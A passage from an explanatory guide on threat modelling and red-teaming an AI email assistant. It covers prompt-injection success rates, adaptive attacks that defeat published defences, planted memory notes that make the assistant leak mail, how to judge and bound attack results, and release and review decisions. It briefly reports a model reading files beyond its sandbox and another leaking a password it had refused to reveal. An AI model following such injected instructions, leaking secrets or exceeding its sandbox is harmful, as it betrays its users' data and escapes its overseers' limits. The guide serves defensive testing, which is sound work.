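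These success rates are already out of date for the best models. Anthropic's September system card includes results from a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for the most robust model from another developer and 24% to 53% for most of the rest.

None of these results can show that a threat model has left something out. The organisers chose the harmful goals in advance, and in the 2026 competition they also chose where the attacker's text would appear. Participants could score by showing that a model failed to resist a known threat, but not by discovering a harm the organisers hadn't thought of.

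### Known threats and tested threats

Baek and colleagues similarly distinguish threats that people have described from threats that somebody has tried out. They sorted the known threats to agents into 32 families, then looked at 22 studies that attacked agents and made materials such as code or attack texts public. Sixteen studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven of the 22 evaluated a defence.

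The studies mostly covered prompt injection, attempts to talk a model out of its rules, poisoned memories and attacks through tools. Fewer covered human oversight or attacks that persist across sessions. Baek and colleagues excluded studies that published no materials, so these counts don't describe the whole field.

A good published score for the mail assistant's rented model therefore mainly provides evidence about entries 2 and 9, which cover instructions hidden in emails and documents. It provides little evidence about entry 11, in which a note planted in one session does harm in another, or entry 15, in which users stop reading what they approve. The company's own red team should spend more of its time on those two entries.

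Baek and colleagues also separate three levels of success, which studies often report under the same name, "attack success rate". For entry 2, the levels would be:

- **The model's reply.** A hostile email changes what the model writes. For example, the assistant's summary repeats the attacker's claim that the message is urgent.
- **The agent's action.** The email changes the agent's goal, plan or next step. The model asks the program to send a confidential document to a stranger.
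- **The system's state.** The attack does something that testers can verify outside the model. The document leaves the company's mail server.

Suppose the model tries to send the document, but the program blocks it because the address isn't on the approved list. If the red team reported this as a successful attack, the mail assistant's developers might replace a control that worked. If it reported a failed attack, they might not realise that the model had followed a stranger's instructions and that only one control had stopped the attack. The red team should therefore report the level the attack reached.

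A lower level doesn't always mean less harm. In entry 14, the data leaks through the assistant's reply, so an attacker only has to change that reply.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays attacks written earlier, while an adaptive attacker sees what fails and changes the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

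A program generated the automated attacks in rounds. It scored each one, kept the most promising and used them to write the next batch. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Two of the defences change the text the model reads. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both defences kept the success rate of a standard set of attacks as low as 1%. An automated search for attacks, adapted to each defence, raised that rate above 95% for both.

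Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so the 95% is not a forecast for an ordinary inbox. But if the mail assistant's team rated entry 2 as low because a filter had stopped every known attack, it should reconsider the rating.

Anthropic's September results for Fable 5.1, a recent model, show how much the attacker matters. Most of the tests used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios.

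| Test | Tries per scenario | Scenarios broken without added safeguards | Scenarios broken with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer's screen, Shade | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks written against an older model | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The added safeguards inspect tool results for hidden instructions, and in the browsing test they also block dangerous actions. In the coding tests, nearly all successful attacks came through the fallback model. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately favoring the attacker. A real attacker wouldn't know the exact setup, and repeated attempts would make detection more likely.

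None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts on Claude coding agents succeeded in July, but the stronger Shade attacks succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios even with safeguards. The two tests used different models, scenarios and safeguards, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, a team that read only the July result could have rated the threat too low.

A fixed test can also become too easy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. In the September system card, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, although it had also changed some test settings. After its own earlier experiments, CAISI concluded that tests of agents need to be adaptive, because red-teaming can reveal new weaknesses in systems that resist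 known attacks.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team sends the mail assistant 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. Let p be the chance that one such email succeeds, and assume that every try has the same chance and doesn't affect the others. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

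p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 300 tries succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 1%, at which 10,000 hostile emails would produce about 100 successes. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the red team would need about 30,000 tries without a success.

In Anthropic's browsing test, for example, Fable 5.1 with safeguards on faced 1,100 attempts (ten at each of 110 scenarios), and none succeeded. The formula gives an upper bound of about 0.27% on the success rate, but ten tries at the same scenario are not independent. With safeguards off, 29 attempts succeeded, all in ten scenarios. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, successes would have appeared in about 26 scenarios.

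Counting the scenarios is therefore safer, and 110 scenarios with no successful attack give an upper bound of about 2.7%. Even this bound assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will do, but Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to Fable 5.1.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumption more seriously because their later tries are more likely to succeed than their earlier ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), three language models attacked one another in 21 scenarios. Depending on the defending model, attackers succeeded on the first try in 0% to 1% of contests and within 15 tries in 7.9% to 16.8%.

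More tries would raise the attackers' success rate even if they learned nothing, so the researchers tested the effect of learning separately on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier tries and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of tries but no memory of them won none of 36.

So 300 unrelated emails provide little evidence about what one persistent attacker could do with 300 tries. If the mail assistant answers strangers automatically, its replies show an attacker how each attempt went, but an attacker learns much less if it only writes drafts for the user. The team should add this to entry 2.

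Hostile emails in real inboxes aren't independent either, because many are copies of one another. Jain and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked once, and they worked again on the same model in 125 of 186 trials. A company might therefore see no successful attacks for months and then hundreds in one morning, when an attacker sends everyone an email that works.

About a third of the replays failed although nobody had fixed anything, so a repaired control may still be broken even if the original attack fails once against it. The red team should repeat the attack many times and write new versions that take the repair into account.

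The team should also retest every threat-model entry that the repair is meant to cover. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending models to trust the main task over later text that contradicted it. Overall, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. They fell from 13 of 45 to none in a scenario about accepting research papers, but stayed at 18 of 45 in one about protecting a secret.

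Clean red-teaming results also lose value as attackers get better tools. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, published on December 2, Kovacs (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Breaking into a network is a different task from hijacking an assistant by email, but the result suggests that a patient, adaptive attack no longer requires a skilled person.

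### Are the successes still new?

If some attacks succeed, the number of repeats helps show whether the red team is still finding new kinds. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised the usual estimate:

chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all successes

Suppose 40 attacks on the mail assistant succeed, and five kinds of attack appear only once among them. The chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 5/40, or 12.5%. If the 40 successes were put in random order, the last would be of a new kind only if none of the other 39 were like it, which is true of five of the 40. The next success will be in almost the same position, because it follows 40 successes instead of 39.

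This estimate needs only one list, unlike capture-recapture, which needs two. It doesn't show how many kinds of attack remain or how harmful they are. It also assumes that the next attack will come from the same red team working in the same way. Testers who earn a bonus for each success have a reason to repeat whatever works, which lowers the estimate without making the threat model more complete. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may be the same one repeated. Zorz also reports that training agents on more prompt injection attacks left them easier to hijack.

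The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind of attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies, so two attacks that differ by a comma count as two of their 8,648 successes. If the mail assistant's team treated every wording as a separate kind, all 40 successes would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. If it used only the six STRIDE categories, the estimate would probably be close to zero. The rule for entries in the threat model makes more sense, which is to count two attacks as different kinds if their paths or remedies differ.

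### Who decides whether an attack worked

When there are thousands of attempts, a program or a language model usually has to judge which ones succeeded. In the 2025 competition, AI systems gave the first verdicts and human experts considered appeals. Appeals probably correct missed successes better than wrongly credited ones, because participants have no reason to appeal a verdict in their favour.

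Dziemian and colleagues used two judges in 32 of their 41 scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. Every score had to exceed 7. The researchers based this threshold on their experience with earlier competitions and did not test it on the new data.

Some cases are hard even for a careful judge. In one of Jain and colleagues' contests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to reveal a password and then included it in an explanation of how to encode a database connection. A judge that checked only for refusals would have marked this as safe.

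Judges' accuracy is often reported as percentage agreement with people, which can be misleading when successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A judge that always answers "failed" agrees with people 99% of the time but misses every success. A judge that catches nine of the ten successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures will report about 29 successes, nearly three times the true number.

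A red-team test that finds no successful attacks is also weaker evidence if the judge misses some successes. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 300 tries with no detected success rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

People should therefore read every reported success, as Nasr and colleagues did, and a random sample of the reported failures. In the example, the second judge reports 971 failures. If people read 200 of them and find no mistakes, the rest could still include about a dozen missed successes.

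The mail assistant's team can make judging the results easier by putting distinctive made-up phrases in confidential test documents and then searching outgoing mail and web requests for them. This won't catch an attack that makes the assistant translate or paraphrase the documents, so people still need to read some of the results.

### A red team with the list and one without it

Testers who have read the threat model know which controls to attack and don't waste days discovering that the agent's document search is read-only. But they are likely to focus on the threats it lists. If all 12 of their successful attacks match entries in the threat model, the list may be good, or the testers may have tried only what was on it.

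An unbriefed red team gets a test copy of the assistant and whatever an outsider could learn about it, but doesn't see the threat list. If ten of the team's 12 findings match entries on the list, the other two are omissions, and the ten matches are better evidence for the list than a briefed team's would be. They don't show that the list includes 83% of all valid threats, because the red team and the people who wrote the list both tend to find the threats that are easy to find. Unbriefed testers may also never discover that the assistant keeps notes.

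The case for running both teams rests more on this reasoning than on measurements. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. But the three had three times as many contests, and "distinct" meant only that the texts weren't identical. Given all the contests, the best attacker might have found more than the three did. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files beyond its sandbox, which is better evidence for a separate team, though it is only one case.

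Suppose the mail assistant's company can pay for ten days of testing. It could give four days to an unbriefed team and six to a briefed one. If it can afford only one team, it can withhold the list for the first few days and then hand it over.

The briefed team should also get the discarded threats and the recorded assumptions, such as "Only the assistant writes the notes." It should focus on attacks that would take outsiders a long time to discover. To test entry 11, for example, a tester has to plant a note one day, wait for a user to start another session, and check where the confidential figures went.

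## When can a team stop, and what should make it start again?

Reviewers and red-teamers can keep finding threats for as long as a company pays them, so the mail assistant's team has to decide when to stop looking and release the assistant. Threat modellers don't even agree on whether a team should ask if its work was good enough.

### "Good", "good enough" or no question at all

Shostack's fourth question is whether the team did "a good job", while the *Threat Modeling Manifesto* uses the phrase "a good enough job". Jim Gumbley left the question out of his guide for developers on software writer Martin Fowler's website.

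Gumbley agrees that teams should reflect on their threat models, but thinks the question belongs outside threat modelling itself. Agile programmers build software in short cycles and adjust after each one, and Gumbley expects them to improve their threat models in the same way, especially if they work on them "little and often". Shostack replies in *Starting Threat Modeling* that teams often neglect such reviews. Threat modelling is also usually new to a team's routine, so it needs its own time.

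Shostack advises a team doing its first threat model to spend as long looking back on the work as doing it. After the mail assistant's one-day workshop, that would mean a second day and another $2,400. Many of the team's complaints may arise because the work is unfamiliar, but Shostack still considers them worth hearing. A team that had already done several threat models would probably get little from spending a whole day looking back.

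Asking "Did we do a good job?" encourages a team to look for improvements, and it will always find some. Asking "Did we do a good enough job?" gives the team a reason to stop, but only if somebody has already decided what the threat model must be good enough for. A team that sets the standard afterwards will be tempted to choose one that its threat model meets. Leaving the question out encourages short, frequent sessions, which works as long as they continue, but nobody is responsible for noticing if they stop.

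Shostack's reply to Gumbley also uses the phrase "good enough", so the wording matters less than what people mean by "good". In *Did we do a good job?*, an online discussion among practitioners, wgildersleeve calls that question the most enigmatic of the four and asks whether anyone would finish a threat model and call it ugly. One reply treats the question as "what could we do better?" Another counts the job as good if the team has identified improvements and has room for more, but a poor threat model passes that test easily because it has the most room for improvement.

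Looking back in this way helps with the next threat model. To decide whether to release this agent, the company needs a standard that it set before seeing the results.

### Five stopping rules

Teams use several rules for when to stop, and a poor threat model can satisfy every one of them.

| Stop when | Benefit | How a poor threat model passes |
|---|---|---|
| The time runs out. | It limits the cost. | The team spends the day discussing foreign spies. |
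| The team has finished the checklist. | It covers well-known threats. | The checklist is older than prompt injection. |
| The last round found nothing new. | It avoids fruitless searching. | The same people looked in the same places. |
| Every threat has a decision and an owner. | Nobody forgets a listed threat. | The list has only three threats. |
| The harm would be tolerable even if an unlisted threat occurred. | It allows for omissions. | The team overlooked a way for data to get out. |

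Of these, time is the weakest sign of quality. In the student study by Scandariato and colleagues, the hours a team spent didn't predict how many valid threats it found. A time limit is still useful because it makes the team choose what to examine first.

A finished checklist appeals to anyone who has to approve many designs because it is easy to verify. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* warns against relying on one, valuing "finding and fixing design issues over checkbox compliance". The rule about the last round has a similar weakness, since two reviewers who learned from the same checklist can overlook the same threats and agree that nothing is missing.

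One participant in the online discussion teaches a stricter version of the fourth rule. Each threat must have a risk rating, each risk must have a decision, and each control must suit its purpose and, if possible, have a test. These checks would catch a threat that the mail assistant's team had listed and then forgotten. But the six valid entries in the first draft could pass every check even though the list omitted planted notes and leaking images.

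Only the last rule covers threats that nobody listed. John Steven, then at the consultancy Cigital, told the training organisation SANS that a threat modeller is "probably never done" and that a company should use its rules for managing risk to decide when to stop. In practice, that means deciding how much harm it can bear.

This rule fails when the team misjudges what the agent can do. Anthropic's reviewers misjudged their incident-response agent, which later got another agent to write code. A team should therefore base its estimate of harm on everything the agent has permission to do, including what it can ask others to do, rather than on how it has behaved so far.

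### A release decision for the mail assistant

Suppose the mail assistant's company sets its standard before testing. Every listed threat must have a decision, an owner and a test, and no single attack may send out more than 50 confidential documents.

The estimates from review and red-teaming can't show that the list of threats is complete. There were probably at least five threats that neither engineer found. None of the 300 hostile emails succeeded, but the true success rate could still be about 1%. The red team's next successful attack had about a one in eight chance of being a new kind.

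These figures don't show how harmful the missing threats are. The team therefore looks at what each finding means for the design.

The tester who posed as a customer and openly asked for next year's price list gives the team a reason to analyse further. The team spends a day going through each kind of confidential document, asking who else might simply request it, and finds, for example, that one supplier could learn what another charges.

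One remedy covers all such requests. The program lets the assistant search only documents marked for customers while it is answering an outsider. The team can end this part of the analysis once new examples stop requiring new remedies, even though it could think of more.

A note that a briefed tester planted on Monday led the assistant to add an outside address to a user's confidential mail on Tuesday. Defending the notes would cost more than they would save users in two years, so the team removes the assistant's permission to keep them and launches without them. The team moves entries 10, 11 and 17 to the list of discarded threats, with instructions to bring them back if the assistant ever gets notes.

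Removing the ability to read and write notes also shortens the remaining analysis, because the assistant then has three actions instead of five. The number of three-step sequences in which it reads something and later sends mail falls from 33 to 12.

The third finding is the missing entry for a departing employee who wants the customer list. The team has by now changed the document search to run with the user's own rights, so the employee could already open the list and send it by hand. The team accepts the risk in writing:

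> A departing employee can have the assistant send the customer list to a private address. The assistant makes this quicker but gives the employee no new access. We accept the risk. The head of sales owns this decision and will reopen it if the assistant gains access to files that its user can't open.

The record shows that the assistant makes the theft easier, which "accepted" alone would leave out. It also gives a person's name and describes a change that would make the reasoning wrong.

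The company then checks its limit of 50 documents. The program allows each user's assistant to send at most five confidential documents a day to new addresses, which keeps a single inbox under the limit. But an attacker can send the same email to all 50 users, and an attack that has worked once often works again, so the company could lose 250 documents in a day.

The team adds a limit of 20 such documents a day for the whole company and has someone read the log every second day. An attack could then take about 40 documents before anyone had a chance to notice. This estimate holds only if mail is the only way documents can leave, so the team also switches off outside links and images in the assistant's answers. The limit also ignores how sensitive each document is. One salary file can do more damage than 50 price lists, so the company keeps the salary folder closed to the assistant.

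With these changes the assistant meets the standard, and the team can release it. The person who approves the launch should sign a document that includes the estimate of missing threats, so that nobody later assumes the approver thought the list was complete.

### What outsiders accept as evidence

A customer may not accept the company's own signature and may ask for a certificate from a third party. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs a certification scheme based on AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

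According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps the applicant close gaps in its policies, working practices and technology. It then tests the agent in production against attacks and failures, including prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and made-up answers. Finally, an audit assesses whether the evidence shows that the applicant meets the standard.

Other organisations have begun to recognise the scheme. Since July 2026, companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of security controls have been able to display an AIUC-1 trustmark if they hold the certificate (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification, which the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and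 agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This recognition makes the certificate more useful in a sale, but it isn't evidence that certified agents suffer fewer attacks.

OWASP compared AIUC-1 with its own list of ten risks for agents. Published in May, OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps each to the other and reports eight priority areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements. OWASP's summary highlights five, all of which matter to the mail assistant:

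- **Agent identity.** The mail server should be able to tell the assistant's actions from its user's, which would help with entry 4.
- **Runtime containment.** Something outside the model must limit a hijacked assistant while it runs.
- **Architectural monitoring.** Somebody has to watch how the parts behave together, since an attack like EchoLeak passes through several parts.
- **Supply chain attestation.** The company needs proof that a model or tool is the version it approved, as in entry 13.
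- **Schema controls.** The program should reject tool requests that don't have the expected form.

A team that treated the certificate as a complete checklist could therefore miss some of the defences that agents need most. OWASP's summary gives no version number for the standard it mapped, and AIUC may have closed some of the gaps since May. Before relying on a supplier's certificate, the mail assistant's team should check which version it covers and compare the eight areas with the latest version of AIUC-1.

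The certificate also has to cover the right system. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends that institutions document a conclusion about each deployment of high-risk AI. The conclusion should be based on evidence, proportionate to the risk and open to revision, and skilled people who had no part in the work should do the review.

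By AIUC's own account, then, a certificate for the rented model wouldn't be enough for the mail assistant, because it wouldn't cover the company's document search or its limits on outgoing mail. A customer might also ask who did the audit, since AIUC helps prepare the systems it later tests.

The customer will probably learn more from the test results than from the trustmark. The company can show which version and permissions the testers had, which attacks worked, what it changed afterwards and who accepted the remaining risk.

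### Events that reopen a threat model

A release decision depends on assumptions about the system and its attackers. Steven told SANS that a threat model becomes less accurate as programmers add to a system or reorganise it. A team should also update it when somebody discovers a new attack, or when attackers gain skill, access or a stronger motive. For the mail assistant, each of these events makes a particular assumption false.

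| Event | Assumption that no longer holds | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets a calendar tool. | Data can leave only by mail. | The list of ways in and out |
| The provider upgrades the rented model. | The model behaves as it did in the tests. | Entries 13 and 18, and the red-team results |
| The team adds notes. | A stranger's text disappears when the session ends. | Entries 10, 11 and 17 |
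| The document search gets permission to write. | A hijacked assistant can't alter documents. | Entry 3 |
| A confidential document leaks. | The control against that threat works. | Every entry that relies on the same control |
| Researchers publish an attack on a similar assistant. | Nobody knows a way past this defence. | Every threat rated low for that reason |

A team can easily overlook a model upgrade because the system diagram stays the same. An upgrade can improve some results and worsen others, so the team should repeat the tests it relied on when deciding to release the agent, even if the provider reports a better overall score.

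A team can reopen a threat model without starting again. Steven advises beginning with whatever is changing in the current release and the main parts it depends on. For example, a calendar service would add one outside party and two data flows to the mail assistant's diagram. These would add eight pairs to the STRIDE chart, which looks like an hour's work.

But the number of possible action sequences grows much faster than the diagram does. If the calendar tool can both read and send invitations, the number of three-step sequences that read something and later send something rises from 12 to 60. Reviewing the 48 new sequences at ten minutes each would take a full working day. A team that planned its time by counting new boxes on the diagram would set aside far too little.

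### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Attackers can also get better at finding flaws in a system that hasn't changed. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent about two months auditing the source code of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and wrote a threat model for it. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says the audit covered only the most critical components because the budget was limited. Quarkslab found 27 vulnerabilities but still judged the code favourably overall, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*.

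While the PHP team was fixing one of the audit's findings, a core developer noticed a separate bug in how PHP manages memory. Someone suggested how an attacker might exploit it, but nobody found a concrete way to do it, and the team prioritized clearer problems. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes the options for a repair. One would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to overload a server, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

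On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported the bug together with a second one, and fixing them became the PHP Foundation's top priority (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The two flaws let an outsider run code without logging in on almost any server using PHP. Calif had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently a few weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026).

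Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers began exploiting the flaws on October 17, four days before the Foundation released its patches. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, saw no initial wave of mass break-ins and thinks the difficulty of exploiting the flaws held most attackers back.

The memory bug was given low priority in 2024 partly because nobody knew how to exploit it. The bug was just as dangerous then, but two years later a small firm could search for a way to exploit it with an AI model that anyone could buy. That made the earlier judgement out of date, even though the faulty code hadn't changed.

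AI explains only part of this case. Calif used no special tools, but it said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model, and that no model can yet find every bug from simple prompts. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed its decision process and lack of resources. Even if nobody had used AI, the team would have had no firm decision on the bug, and the fourth stopping rule would have exposed that. The team had repeatedly discussed the threat without accepting it, fixing it or giving anyone the power to choose a repair.

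The Foundation has since postponed the fix for a third flaw to a routine release because an attack would require "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). This is a better reason than "nobody has found a way" because website owners can check their settings.

It's still weaker than it sounds. Greig cites an analysis that identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. If only one in 100,000 had the unlikely combination, there would be about 51 targets, and an attacker could scan for them. The delay may be sensible for the Foundation, which has to consider all of PHP's users, but it would be a mistake for anyone who owns one of those targets.

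The mail assistant's team can apply the same distinction to its own low ratings. A rating based on "the document search can't write" depends on the system, and its basis stays true until somebody changes the permissions. But if a rating is based on "our filter has stopped every known attack", it needs a review date even if nobody plans to change the assistant, because that claim depends on what attackers know and can become false overnight.

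### How organisations keep threat models current

Most published guidance favours regular review. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* values "continuous refinement over a single delivery". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 4* recommends periodic reviews in which a team asks whether its risk ratings are still right, what has changed in the system and whether the right people are taking part. The team should also ask whether any controls have become obsolete or redundant, so a review can make a threat model shorter. For example, when the mail assistant's team removed the notes, it no longer needed a rule for checking old ones.

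There is little evidence on how well organisations follow this advice, and nobody seems to have measured whether regular reviews prevent incidents. The available cases aren't encouraging. OpenClaw's maintainers updated their defences but not their list of threats. Many of the open-source developers Kaur and colleagues interviewed thought about threats only when a new feature seemed to need it, which would miss a change in attackers' abilities.

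The PHP Foundation responded to October's emergency with dozens of changes to how it works. It says its leadership would now hear much sooner about a serious vulnerability that is hard to fix. These changes are too recent to judge. Website owners also still have to install the patches, and researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never receive one, as Greig reported.

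For the mail assistant, a one-hour review by three people every quarter would cost $1,200 a year, half the price of the original workshop. A change made at a random time would wait six weeks on average for the next review, so the team should also review each change to the model, tools or permissions before it takes effect.

The program can help enforce this by comparing the current tool descriptions, permissions and model version with the ones the team reviewed, and refusing to send mail if they differ. This check would catch a new tool or a wider permission straight away. It wouldn't catch a newly published attack, or an upgrade the provider makes without changing the model's version number, so somebody still has to follow the news and repeat some of the tests at each quarterly review.
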